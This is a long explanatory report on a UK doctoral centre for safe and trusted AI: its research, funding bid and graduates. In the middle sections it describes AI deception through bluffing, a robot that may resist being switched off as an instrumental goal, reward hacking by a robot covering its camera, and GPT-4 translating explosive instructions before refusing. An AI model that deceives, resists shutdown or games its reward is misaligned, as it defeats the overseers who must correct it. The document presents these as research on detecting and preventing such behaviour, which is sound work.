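A method that helps a disadvantaged group may be illegal. Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, treating one person less favourably than another because of race is direct discrimination, and with few exceptions a good purpose is no defence. Indirect discrimination means applying the same rule to everyone when it puts one group at a particular disadvantage. An organisation can defend such a rule by showing that it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

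*Investigating the Legality of Bias Mitigation Methods in the United Kingdom* (Jorgensen, Waller and colleagues, 2023) considers how the law applies to methods for reducing bias in models. The crucial question is how far a method makes a model rely on a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Removing race from the inputs reduces that reliance, though a postcode may still provide much of the same information. Setting a different pass mark for each race increases the reliance. If a bank lends to White applicants with scores above 600 and Black applicants with scores above 550, a White applicant with 580 could say that the bank would have approved an otherwise identical Black applicant.

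The models in *Not So Fair* would raise the same issue in Britain. They used only race and credit score, so they could hardly equalise approvals without treating some people with the same score differently because of race. *Bias Mitigation Methods*, by Waller, Rodrigues and colleagues, also points to practical limits and problems of regulatory compliance. A developer can't settle these by reducing the measured gap between racial groups, because a court would look at how the system treated a particular person and why.

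### Code that almost works

People also need to know when to trust the code that language models write. Shahin Honarvar's benchmark, *Turbulence* (Honarvar, van der Wilk and Donaldson, 2023), tests whether a model that solves one programming problem can solve others almost identical to it. The benchmark, presented at the software-testing conference ICST in 2025, has 60 question templates with blanks for numbers or text. One asks for a Python function that adds up the even numbers between two positions in a list. Filling in each template 100 ways gives 6,000 questions, and those from the same template should be equally hard.

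A program checks each answer by running it on a fixed set of tests, then on random inputs to see whether it gives the same results as a correct solution. Honarvar and colleagues put every question to five models five times at each of two temperatures, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Of the resulting 300,000 answers, these shares passed:

| Model | Passed at temperature 0 | Passed at default temperature |
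|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 84.8% | 82.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 61.7% | 61.3% |
| CodeLlama, 13 billion parameters | 32.7% | 29.3% |
| CodeLlama, 7 billion parameters | 29.0% | 24.8% |
| Command | 5.6% | 6.3% |

More worryingly, a model could answer some questions from a template correctly but fail another from the same template all five times, which the averages don't show. At the default temperature, this happened to GPT-4 on 21 of the 60 templates and to the larger CodeLlama on 50. The smaller CodeLlama could write a function to add up the first 51 multiples of a number, but failed every time when the question asked for the first 56.

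At temperature 0, about nine in ten of GPT-4's wrong answers were programs that ran but gave the wrong result. Nearly a third of those passed the fixed tests and failed only on the random inputs. GPT-3.5, for example, wrote a function for finding prime factors that worked for many numbers but failed to give 2 as a prime factor of itself. A programmer who tried it on a few larger numbers might not notice the error.

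Newer models have since replaced all five and would almost certainly score much higher. Honarvar and colleagues expected their method to stay useful longer than their results, because anyone can write new templates for a newer model. The method resembles the local robustness checks for image classifiers, but the correct answer changes with each question and the method offers no proof.

### How much of this is symbolic?

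Much of this research uses little symbolic AI. Wachowiak's study of robots used a questionnaire, and the gaze detector learns from data. Jorgensen compared standard machine-learning models. In Kori's work, the debate has a symbolic structure, but neural networks choose the arguments and judge their strength. The centre's other projects on argumentation include Gabriel Freedman's on checking claims with language models, Fabrizio Russo's on finding causes in data and Madeleine Waller's on identifying reasons for bias.

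The studies of users and fairness still help people who work with symbolic methods decide what a specification should contain. Honarvar's test programs are precise specifications, which is why a computer could mark 300,000 answers. Demographic parity is also precise enough for a verifier to check, but the lending models that came within half a percentage point of satisfying it harmed Black applicants the most.

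## Have its students worked on the alignment of advanced AI?

A small group of the centre's students has worked on alignment since the first cohort started in 2019, often because they were already interested in it. The earliest projects used symbolic methods to study how a machine could reason about conflicting human values. Later students used diagrams of cause and effect to define deception, intention and goal-directedness, which matter more as AI systems get better at planning and influencing people.

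### Values that conflict

Jazon Szabo became interested in machine ethics through an undergraduate project, according to STAI CDT's *Jazon Szabo*. STAI CDT's *Paper by Jason Szabo on importance of values and norms* (2020) summarises Szabo's first paper at the centre, which dealt with norms, the enforced rules that often protect a society's values. The paper extended an existing design for software agents so that they could reason about norms in line with those values. Norms and values can conflict. For example, a ban on vehicles in a park protects people on foot, but an agent acting to protect their safety should still let an ambulance in.

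People also disagree about values. One response is to give each ethical theory a weight that reflects how many people support it. Each action gets a score under each theory, and the machine chooses the action with the highest weighted average. A theory with few supporters can then determine the outcome if its scores are huge. If two actions score 1 and 0 under a theory with 99 per cent of the weight, and 0 and 1,000 under a theory with 1 per cent, their averages are 0.99 and 10, so the machine chooses the second. Szabo and three colleagues studied this problem, called fanaticism, and proposed alternatives to the average, such as the median, which would lead the machine to choose the first action.

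In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2026) argue that the weights should also depend on the situation. In their example, a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital can save only one of two rooms. The left room holds insulin, scarce because of a military blockade, and the right room holds an unconscious patient. The robot uses two moral theories. Under act utilitarianism, it calculates the consequences of each action. Under two-level utilitarianism, it follows a rule if it has one, here to save lives wherever possible, and otherwise calculates the consequences. Its limited computing power makes these calculations unreliable, so it multiplies the weight behind each calculated score by 0.1, then rescales the weights for each room to add up to 1.

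| | Starting weight | Weight, left room | Score, left room | Weight, right room | Score, right room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Weighted average | | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

Both theories rank the left room above the right one, but the robot goes to the right. This violates the weak Pareto principle, under which an action that every theory ranks above another should rank above it overall. Szabo and Modgil prove that a broad class of methods, including the usual weighted average, can violate the principle when weights depend on context. They consider this acceptable and compare it to Simpson's paradox. For example, a university can admit a higher share of women than of men in every department but a lower share overall, if more women apply to the more selective departments.

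The example gives some reason to doubt their conclusion. Both scores for the left room come from unreliable calculations, but the rescaling cancels this out and leaves the weights at 0.6 and 0.4. The outcome also depends on how high the second theory's scores are. If they were 2 and 1 instead of 4 and 3, that theory would prefer the left room by the same margin, but the averages would be 1.4 and 0.87 and the robot would go left. With fixed weights, shifting both scores equally could never change the choice. Szabo and Modgil don't claim that machines should adjust weights in this way, and they leave the best method to further work.

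Alex Jackson, from the same cohort, planned to have a machine discuss people's values with them. STAI CDT's *Alex Jackson* describes a system that would build a model of someone's morality through argument, point out contradictions and offer explanations to help resolve them. The system could then apply the model in new situations.

Szabo and Modgil imagine a conversation of this kind, in which an assistant helps a user, Sally, choose between holidays in Malaga and Lanzarote. Sally prefers Malaga after comparing carbon footprints. The assistant points out that she has previously chosen good-value hotels, which favours Lanzarote. Sally replies that the hotel matters less this time, because the weather will be too good to spend much time inside. The assistant has learned when one value outweighs the other, which it couldn't have learned from a list of past bookings.

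A machine that argues well might also change the values it is supposed to learn. *Towards Dialogues for Joint Human-AI Reasoning and Value Alignment* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil, 2024) proposes moving from persuasion to inquiry, in which the human and the machine reason together towards an answer. An observer may struggle to tell inquiry from persuasion, since the difference lies partly in what the machine intends.

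### What counts as intention?

Francis Rhys Ward, of the 2020 cohort, started with a symbolic project and moved to questions of intention and deception. In an interview with Imperial College London, Ward described reading articles on alignment while travelling round Europe and deciding that it was probably the most important and interesting problem to work on. Ward then proposed a master's project at Imperial that combined computational argumentation with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. As a PhD student at the centre, Ward turned to game theory and causal models, and ran a reading group on the safety of smarter-than-human AI.

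This research mainly uses causal influence diagrams. Circles stand for events, squares for decisions, and diamonds for the agent's utility, a number that measures how well things turn out from its point of view. An arrow means that one thing affects another, and a dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. Each arrow is assigned a rule or a probability, so a researcher can calculate the effects of a change.

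*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who burns down his garage to claim the insurance and destroys Alice's car as a side effect. In a diagram of this example, arrows run from Bob's decision to the insurance payment and from the payment to his utility. A third arrow runs from the decision to the car, but no arrow leads on from the car.

Under their definition, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would have been at least as good as the one it chose, had that other action guaranteed the same outcome. Suppose the payment is worth £50,000 to Bob and the garage £20,000. The fire then gains him £30,000, while doing nothing gains him nothing. If the payment were certain without a fire, doing nothing would gain him £50,000, so Bob intended to get the payment. If the loss of the car were certain, doing nothing would still gain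 him nothing and he would still prefer the fire, so he didn't intend to destroy the car, even if he knew it would burn.

More formally, an agent that chose policy π intends a set of outcomes Y if there is another policy π′ such that

expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′ with Y fixed as π would have caused it,

and no smaller set passes the same test. The last condition keeps out side effects. In another of the paper's examples, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to pay less tax, but wouldn't give if she got only one of these benefits. She intends all three, but not the newsletter that comes with the donation.

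Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if, in a diagram of the system, the outcome lies on a path of arrows from the agent's decision to its utility. A designer can use the diagram to look for dangerous intentions before building the system. For example, if a robot has to fetch coffee and somebody might switch it off first, staying on lies on the path to the coffee, so the robot may intend to resist being switched off. Researchers call staying on an instrumental goal in this case, because the robot would pursue it only as a means to something else.

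The definition of intention covers only outcomes that give the agent a reason to act. Someone who blows up a plane to collect the insurance on it doesn't intend the passengers' deaths in this sense, although the law may treat the deaths as murder. An AI system could cause serious harm that it foresees but doesn't intend, so a test for intention can't replace a test for harm.

### Deception without words

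In *Honesty Is the Best Policy: Defining and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023), Ward, Toni, Belardinelli and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind define deception as intentionally causing another agent to believe something false that the deceiver does not believe.

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) applies the definition to a game between a defender and an attacker. Only the defender knows whether it is strong or weak, and it is usually strong. It can defend or retreat, and the attacker sees this choice before deciding whether to attack. For example, the defender might be strong nine times in ten and get 2 points if the attacker holds back, plus 1 point if it defends when strong or retreats when weak. The attacker wants to attack only a weak defender.

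The defender's best policy is to defend whether it is strong or weak. The attacker then learns nothing from seeing it defend, and holds back because the odds are nine to one that the defender is strong. A retreat would reveal weakness and bring an attack, so a weak defender gets 2 points by defending and only 1 by retreating.

When the defender is weak, this bluff meets every part of the definition. The attacker acts as it would if it knew the defender was strong, so it counts as believing, falsely, that the defender is strong. The defender doesn't believe this itself. The bluff is also intentional. If the attacker were certain to hold back anyway, a weak defender would get 3 points by retreating and 2 by defending, so it would stop bluffing. This shows that it bluffs to make the attacker hold back.

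The definition concerns beliefs rather than statements, so it covers a silent bluff like this one and a misleading selection of true facts. It excludes honest mistakes, such as a chatbot repeating an error that it also relies on in its other answers. But it includes indifference to the truth, since the deceiver only has to lack the belief, not hold the opposite one. Belief and intention are both defined by behaviour here, so a tester doesn't have to settle whether a program has a mind.

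### Testing GPT-4

A tester usually can't read an AI system's beliefs or utility, so Ward and colleagues also give a definition of intention that can be tested from behaviour. The tester guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system changes what it does. They prove that this definition agrees with the original one for an agent that makes the best choice however its surroundings change and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

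They first applied the test to agents that other researchers had trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. Two of these agents would have behaved much the same on ordinary levels. One had trained only on levels with the coin at the far end. When the researchers placed the coin directly in front of it, it still ran to the end, so getting the coin wasn't a sufficient reason for its behaviour. The other had trained with coins in many places and did change course, which shows that it intended to get the coin.

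The researchers tested GPT-4 by changing the prompt. A user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. This is evidence that GPT-4 gave its first answer to get the user to seek medical help. In another test, the researchers instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user had said the word, but continued if the user said "apple" instead.

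The result of a third test was harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, in which case the teaching was unintentional. They also suggest that the name may have changed how GPT-4 weighed being helpful against avoiding harm, in which case the teaching may have been intentional. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, because an extra sentence in a prompt can change more than the one outcome the tester wants to hold fixed.

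These conversations were demonstrations of the method, and GPT-4 is now several generations old. The method needs only a prompt, so a tester could repeat it on a current model, preferably many times and in different words. Testing for deception is harder, because the tester must also find out whether the model believes what it tells people. One way is to watch what the model does next. A coding agent that tells its user a program works but keeps looking for a bug in it isn't acting as though it believes its report.

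### How goal-directed is an agent?

Many warnings about advanced AI assume that it will pursue goals, but some systems do this far more than others. According to STAI CDT, Matt MacDermott's thesis project was on safe reinforcement learning. It led to work on measuring how much a system pursues goals. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people may attribute a goal to a system when this helps them predict its behaviour. The paper's measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, quantifies how much attributing a goal helps with prediction.

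In their example, a mouse has cheese to its left or right and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. An observer who knows nothing about the mouse's goal would give each direction a probability of 0.5. An observer who thinks it wants the cheese has to allow for mistakes. The measure allows for them by assuming the most random behaviour that achieves a given level of success. For a single decision, the probability of each action is then proportional to e^(β × expected utility), where β represents the mouse's skill. With the best-fitting value of β, the predicted probability of moving towards the cheese is 0.8.

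The score is the improvement in the average logarithm of the predicted probability:

0.8 ln(0.8) + 0.2 ln(0.2) − ln(0.5) ≈ 0.19.

A mouse that always gets the cheese scores ln(2), or about 0.69. One that moves at random scores 0, as does any agent whose actions can't affect the outcome. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because such consistent behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. The maximum grows with the number of decisions, reaching 6.9 for ten choices like this one, so scores from tasks of different lengths aren't directly comparable.

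If nobody knows the agent's goal, a program can search for the one that best predicts its behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues tried both versions in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares where an agent must reach a goal near a cliff while the wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. In one experiment they enlarged the goal from one square to four and scored an agent that behaved optimally each time:

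| Size of goal | Score for the true goal | Score for the best goal found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the true goal mostly falls as the goal gets larger, because a larger goal is easier to reach and reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. The other score stays high because the agent heads for the nearest part of the goal, and a narrower goal predicts that behaviour well. The search isn't perfect, though. With a goal of one square, it could in principle have found the true goal and scored 37.8.

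In the other experiment, the agent made some of its moves at random. When a tenth of its moves were random, it scored only 2.4 for the true goal but 26.1 for the best goal found. A likely reason is that the measure is based on agents making fewer mistakes where mistakes are more serious, such as at the edge of a cliff, whereas this agent was equally likely to move at random everywhere. Both scores fell almost to zero once seven-tenths of its moves were random.

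The score can depend heavily on which variables the tester assumes the goal could be about. Any program with fixed responses is perfectly goal-directed towards producing those responses, so scoring a language model on its own text would reveal little. If the tester leaves out what the system is actually pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low. It also reflects only the situations in which the tester observed the system, so it could miss a goal that the system pursues only after the test.

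Calculating the score involves running other policies in the same environment, which may be impractical for large systems. MacDermott and colleagues ran their experiments on a laptop. In later work, they hoped to measure goals in terms of a network's internal activity, so that the result would not depend on behaviour alone.

### The workshops and the later cohorts

Ward, MacDermott, Henrik Åslund, Nandi Schoots and Dylan Cope also organised a workshop with Rob Kirk of University College London on 2 November 2022. STAI CDT's *Safe and Trustworthy AI Workshop 2022* (2022) reports more than 150 attendees, over three times the number of students the centre had admitted by then. The 39 posters came from the centre and institutions including Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Google.

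Everitt, who co-wrote the papers on deception, intention and goal-directedness, gave a talk on causality in AI risk. The other speaker was Jesse Clifton, lead researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, where Ward had done an internship on AI manipulation. The Safe and Trusted AI centre supported the workshop. The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund concerned with risks to humanity's future, supported prizes for the five best posters.

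The second workshop took place on 9 July 2023 at the International Conference on Logic Programming in London. Åslund and Ward organised it with two of the centre's leaders, Black and Belardinelli. According to STAI CDT's *2023 Workshop on Safe and Trustworthy AI (STAI 23)* (2023), the workshop included a discussion of how researchers in AI ethics relate to those concerned with catastrophic risk. Willis won second prize for best presentation with a talk on agents that share their rewards.

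Thesis topics have also moved closer to the systems that most concern alignment researchers. Three of the twelve students STAI CDT lists for 2024 mention large language models in the opening lines of their profiles, compared with none of the eleven it lists for 2019. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 probably explains much of the change. The centre's own funded intakes had ended by 2024, so the new topics may also reflect what other funders wanted. Some of them, such as crime prediction and automated marking, don't concern alignment.

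Nathalie Kirch studies the robustness and mechanistic interpretability of language models. Mechanistic interpretability means working out what the parts of a neural network compute. Israel Mason-Williams plans to combine interpretability with comparisons of how closely the behaviour of different networks matches. These methods might help with the C-4 test, because a tester could look inside the model for signs that it had recognised the instructions.

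Basak Kocaoglu's project uses logic to study reward hacking, in which an agent earns its reward without doing what the designer wanted. It aims to represent cases where several causal paths each lead to that result. Suppose a cleaning robot gets a reward whenever its camera sees no dirt, and it both covers the camera and sweeps the dirt under a rug. Undoing either trick alone wouldn't change the reward, so a test that removes one cause at a time would wrongly suggest that neither matters. With a logic that represents both paths, the designer could see that closing one loophole isn't enough.

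## What happened when the centre sought new funding?

The centre's grant from UKRI paid for five intakes, the last in October 2023. To keep recruiting at the same scale, its leaders had to win a new grant in open competition. Their bid reached the second stage, but UKRI didn't fund it.

### The rules of the competition

Universities had until 23 February 2023 to submit outlines of their proposed centres. The government announced the £117 million budget in March, according to its *£54 million boost to develop secure and trustworthy AI research*. UKRI expected the money to support 10 to 15 centres, each with at least 50 students over five annual intakes. Each award would last eight and a half years, enough for six months of preparation and for all five intakes to complete four-year PhDs.

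Bidders who already ran a centre had no formal advantage. UKRI set no target for renewals, judged them by the same criteria as new centres and gave reviewers no information about existing centres. These bidders could describe their record only in a ten-page case that also had to cover training, management and environmental sustainability.

UKRI wanted centres on the "applications and implications" of AI, and each had to address at least one of seven priority areas, such as health, food or defence. One of the seven was responsible and trustworthy AI, where UKRI wanted students to learn about fairness, bias and ethics as well as technical methods. Bids on the mathematical and computational foundations of AI, with no clear application to a priority area, belonged in a separate competition run by the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council. A centre for symbolic AI could therefore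 compete if its leaders presented logic and verification as ways to make AI trustworthy, rather than as subjects worth studying for their own sake.

### The STaR-AI bid

Elizabeth Black, who became the centre's director that spring, led the bid for a successor called Safe, Trusted and Responsible AI (STaR-AI). Her team had nine members, including Alessandra Russo, Francesco Belardinelli and Dalal Alrajeh from Imperial. After panel meetings on 25 and 26 April, UKRI (2023) invited 32 bidders, including Black's team, to submit full proposals by 13 July. It published a summary of each outline to help the bidders find partners. Bidders could improve their plans before the deadline but not change them substantially, so STaR-AI's summary is a good guide to what Black's team would have offered. It doesn't include a planned number of students.

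The team still argued for symbolic AI on the grounds that explicit models are easier to verify and explain. They added that the popularity of data-driven AI had increased Britain's need for people with these skills. But they now called the symbolic approach "complementary", and planned to train every student in both traditions and in hybrids that use the strengths of one to offset the weaknesses of the other. In 2019 King's College London had described a programme focused only on model-based techniques.

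This change would have brought the training closer to the research students were already doing. Goodall's shields and Kori's debates both rely on neural networks, and a student trained only in logic would have struggled with either project.

The 2019 students were already supposed to gain a deep understanding of AI's ethical, societal and legal implications. STaR-AI would have gone further by admitting people without a computer science background and giving students supervisors from several disciplines. The core training would have included social science, law and philosophy, and students would have learned about applications in finance, health, logistics and security. STaR-AI would have kept the group project and the hackathon.

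Black's team also wanted users to have well-placed confidence that a trusted system's decisions are appropriate and "uphold societal values", whereas the centre's own definition mentions only confidence in the system and its decisions. Nobody can prove that a decision upholds society's values until someone has specified what those values require. Even a precise rule can harm the people it is meant to help, as Jorgensen's lending models did, so there was good reason to bring in people who study law and society.

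The wider programme would have left some students less time for research. Students would still have had about four years, and someone with a law degree would have needed much of the first to learn the logic and machine learning that a computer scientist already knew. By contrast, Henriksen's first verifier grew out of a master's thesis on the same subject. The team planned to give each student a personal training plan, which would have helped fill gaps in their knowledge but would not have given them more time.

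### UKRI's decision

UKRI announced the results on the eve of the AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. It had chosen 12 centres at 16 universities, and STaR-AI was not among them. UKRI didn't explain its choices in the announcement, and neither it nor the centre appears to have published a reason since.

The decision is poor evidence of how well the existing centre had performed. Twenty of the 32 invited bids are missing from the final list, and UKRI deliberately withheld information about existing centres from its reviewers. Swansea University also failed to win funding for a successor to its own centre, which trains students to analyse very large data sets. Two other bids with "responsible" in their titles were also unsuccessful.

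The new awards averaged £9.75 million, compared with £6.25 million in 2019, so a larger budget paid for four fewer centres. Partners added £110 million in cash, expertise and the use of facilities.

### Safety after a system goes into use

At least three of the 12 funded centres work mainly on making AI safe or trustworthy. Heriot-Watt University and the University of Edinburgh run one on dependable robots, whose students can test their work in a laboratory fitted out as a home. The centre's planned leaders included Ekaterina Komendantskaya, who had worked on the problem of the missing specification for neural networks. Edinburgh also runs a centre on language technology, such as chatbots and voice assistants, with plans for more than 50 students. The bidders behind SUSTAIN, a funded centre for farming and food led by the University of Lincoln, proposed combining symbolic methods with neural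 networks so that people could understand the systems' decisions.

SAINTS, at the University of York, is the closest to the London centre in subject. Its leaders planned to train 60 researchers in the "lifelong safety assurance" of autonomous systems. Assurance here means using tests, analysis and experience to justify the claim that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It has to be lifelong because that claim can stop being true. Developers may retrain the system, or it may continue to learn while in use. People may also change how much they rely on it as they discover what it does well.

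Cancer screening, one of the York team's examples, shows why the people matter. Suppose a program misses 5 in every 100 cancers, and a radiologist who reads every scan catches four of those five, so together they miss 1 in 100. After a year of good results, the hospital asks the radiologist to read only half the scans, chosen at random. The miss rate is still 1 in 100 for that half but 5 in 100 for the other, so the average rises to 3 in 100. A patient with cancer is now three times as likely to go undiagnosed, even though the program hasn't changed and any proof about its neural network still holds.

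A verifier can't detect such a change, just as it couldn't detect that a cleaner had polished the delivery robot's floor. Somebody has to count how many scans the radiologist reads and know which changes should reopen the safety case. But this kind of evidence is weaker than a proof. The hospital might need many months of results to notice that missed cancers had risen from 1 in 100 to 3 in 100, and patients would suffer in the meantime. A proof works best as one part of a larger safety case, alongside continued monitoring of the assumptions behind it.

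SAINTS grew out of the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, which the charity Lloyd's Register Foundation and the University of York set up in 2018. That programme had already produced two methods for making safety cases, AMLAS for components that use machine learning and SACE for whole autonomous systems in complex surroundings. In Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Doctoral Training Centre for next generation of Safe AI experts*, SAINTS's director, Ibrahim Habli, argued that such methods meant "we don't need to reinvent the wheel". York's approach came from industries that had long had to show regulators their machines were safe, whereas the London centre started with logic and looked for safety problems to apply it to.

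York's partners reflect this background. In the University of York's *SAINTS CDT partnership with NATS*, the air traffic control company says it wants to support its controllers with autonomous tools and expects to need ways of assuring any AI in its safety-critical systems. Lloyd's Register Foundation also planned student secondments to regulators and policymaking bodies.

The first SAINTS students were due to start in the 2024–25 academic year. The centre has since shortened its name to Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems and offered funded places for September 2026 (SAINTS CDT, *UKRI AI CDT in Safe AI Systems (SAINTS)*). It recruits from computer science, philosophy, law, sociology and economics, and its research also draws on engineering and health sciences. The University of York's *UKRI AI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems (SAINTS)* describes it as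 the UK's first multidisciplinary PhD programme "focused solely on the safety" of AI. That claim depends on the words "multidisciplinary" and "solely", because King's and Imperial had been training students in safe AI since 2019, though most were computer scientists and the programme also covered trust.

### King's keeps the name

King's revived the STaR-AI name for its own programme, the King's Prize Doctoral Programme in Safe, Trusted and Responsible Artificial Intelligence. The programme's staff come from the departments of Informatics and Digital Humanities and from the Dickson Poon School of Law. King's says the programme builds on the success of the UKRI centre, but does not mention Imperial.

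As the 2023 bid proposed, the programme accepts people from many disciplines and gives them supervisors from more than one. Some students work on new verification techniques that could help certify an AI system as safe. Others study AI's effects on work and labour, or develop ways for people and AI systems to work together. King's no longer mentions symbolic AI when describing the programme, although verification usually depends on it. A student could apparently complete the programme without using symbolic methods, whereas applicants to the UKRI centre had to explain which parts of their project were symbolic.

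King's doesn't say how many places STaR-AI has or name an outside funder. It generally recruits at least five students a year to its cohort programmes, for at least three years. At that minimum, STaR-AI would train 15 people, whereas UKRI normally required a centre to train 50. Some of the 15 would be law and digital humanities students, so the number working on formal methods could be very small.

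Applications are open for the next intake. King's College London lists STaR-AI among the funded routes to a PhD in its informatics department but no longer lists the UKRI centre. The department's deadline for entry in October 2027 is 15 January 2027, though it may consider later applications if funding remains.

Imperial has no obvious replacement for the centre. The only centre it leads in UKRI's new round is in digital healthcare. Imperial researchers still supervise work on safe AI, including in the Formal Methods in AI Lab, where Alexander Goodall and Omar Adalat study. Anyone wanting to join them would probably have to apply for an ordinary PhD and find a studentship, without the shared training that the centre gave each cohort.

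### A centre without its own studentships

After 2023, the UKRI centre still took students but now depended on other people's grants. It advertised affiliated places for 2024, but its application page for the following year listed only one, starting in June 2025 (STAI CDT).

That place was on a project about auditing AI tools that help people write Wikipedia articles. Arabic is the world's fifth most spoken language, but its Wikipedia has only a tenth as many articles as the English one and fewer than 4,000 editors. AI could help them write more, but it could also add errors that later AI systems would learn from, since developers train their models on Wikipedia. The student was to use computational argumentation to develop a way for editors to agree on what an audit should check and which compromises they would accept. One editor might care most about accurate citations, for example, and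 another about whose history the articles leave out. The grant came from a £3.5 million project involving seven universities, described in King's College London's *Participatory auditing of AI assistants for article generation*.

According to the same advert, the centre was then supporting more than 60 PhD students. Those who started on UKRI funding in October 2023 will complete their four years in autumn 2027, unless they study part-time or take a break. The student on the Wikipedia project would have funding until 2029. The centre hasn't said how long it will keep running activities for students who remain after its own cohorts leave.

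The centre is still running events for now. Besides the sandpit and the showcase, it held a panel discussion on AI assurance in June 2026, chaired by Caitlin Bentley, one of its co-directors and a member of the STaR-AI bid team. It has also taken part in a conference for all of UKRI's AI centres, where a King's student, Sinem Görücü, ran a workshop in which researchers made memes about AI's environmental impact (STAI CDT). At the 2026 Great Exhibition Road Festival in South Kensington, Goodall and Adalat helped run an exhibit called "Can You Train AI to Stay Safe?". Visitors chose either Pac-Man or a driving simulator, then set the training parameters for a reinforcement learning agent by answering a quiz (STAI CDT, 2026).

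## Where have its graduates gone?

The centre announced its first graduate, Patrick Henriksen, in December 2023. It doesn't appear to have published how many students have finished since then, or where they work. Public profiles and announcements give both a thesis title and a later job for six people:

| Graduate | Cohort | University | Thesis | First post after the PhD | Current post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
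| Patrick Henriksen | 2019 | Imperial | *Robust Neural Networks: Verification, Training, and Repair* | Safe Intelligence, a verification company | Not confirmed |
| Hana Kopecka | 2019 | King's | *Understandable AI Explanations* | Not stated | Postdoctoral fellow in human–AI interaction, employer not named |
| Mackenzie Jorgensen | 2020 | King's | *Mitigating Negative Impacts from Socio-Technical AI* | Researcher, Alan Turing Institute | Northumbria University, job title not given |
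| Fabrizio Russo | 2020 | Imperial | *Causal Discovery for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* | Research associate, Imperial | Research associate or research fellow, Imperial |
| Francis Rhys Ward | 2020 | Imperial | *Formalising and Evaluating Deception in AI Agents* | Not stated | Research director, Arrow, an AI safety non-profit |
| Avinash Kori | Not stated | Imperial | *Towards Human like Visual Reasoning* | Research fellow, Imperial, for 12 months | Not confirmed |

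Most of the six went on to academic research. Kori won a prize fellowship from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council in 2025 and planned to apply for longer posts when it ended (STAI CDT's *Q&A* (2025)). Russo had already worked in credit risk for six years, finishing as head of data science at the consultancy 4most. Russo's *Fabrizio Russo* dates the start of the job at Imperial to January 2025. Russo's lecture *Causal Discovery for Trustworthy AI* (2026) lists a research fellowship from June of that year, but Imperial College London's *Dr Fabrizio Russo* still gives the earlier title.

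In *Hana Kopecka*, Kopecka reports a first degree in sociology and social policy. So the centre admitted at least one social scientist in its first year, long before the STaR-AI bid proposed recruiting social scientists deliberately.

### Henriksen and Safe Intelligence

Henriksen got a job at Safe Intelligence through Alessio Lomuscio's research group rather than through one of the centre's industrial partners. Henriksen had been a master's student in the group and was one of three people who joined it through the centre in 2019 (SAIL's *Three new PhD students join the group!*, 2019). Before that, Henriksen had spent summers at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment and the Norwegian Computing Centre (STAI CDT's *Patrick Henriksen*). By the time STAI CDT (2023) announced the completed PhD, Henriksen was working full-time at Safe Intelligence, researching robustness and turning the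 methods into software.

Lomuscio founded Safe Intelligence in 2021 to sell verification techniques developed at Imperial, and is its chief technology officer. Steven Willmott is chief executive. Silverman reports in *Safe Intelligence raises £4m to build safe and reliable AI* that investors led by Amadeus Capital Partners put in £4.15 million. The company's software checks how a customer's model responds to a whole range of changes, such as every change in light a sunset could produce, and can retrain the model to handle them better. Possible uses include lending decisions and autonomous cargo aircraft.

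The company has also worked on rotation, scaling and shifts, which are awkward for proofs that put a box around a picture. A company profile published with *BDD, ADR, PRD, WTF*, a conference talk by staff member Cichra, describes H²V, a method that combines two mathematical tools. The first is a space-filling curve, a line that winds through every part of a region and so reduces several dimensions to one. For example, all the combinations of rotation and enlargement form a square, which a program can search by following the curve. The second is a Hölder condition, which limits how fast the network's scores can change along the curve.

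In a simplified version, let g(s) be the right answer's lead over the next-highest score at position s on a curve that runs from 0 to 1. For two kinds of change, the condition is

|g(s) − g(t)| ≤ H · |s − t|^(1/2).

If the lead at a tested position is m, the answer can't change within a distance of (m/H)². With m = 4 and H = 20, each test covers 0.04 of the line on either side, so 13 evenly spaced tests with leads of at least 4 cover all of it. With four kinds of change, such as rotation, scaling and shifts in two directions, the power falls from 1/2 to 1/4, so the distance shrinks to (m/H)⁴ and the same coverage takes 313 tests.

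The result is a proof only if H is large enough. If the true value were 40, the 13 tests would rule out failure on about a quarter of the line, and the network might fail somewhere in the rest. The company says it has validated image classifiers with up to 300 million parameters, including vision transformers, and that the guarantee depends on specified conditions. The largest of these is more than twice the size of the largest network in the 2026 verification contest. But a rotation or shift can be described with only a few numbers, whereas some of the contest's proofs allowed every input value to change independently.

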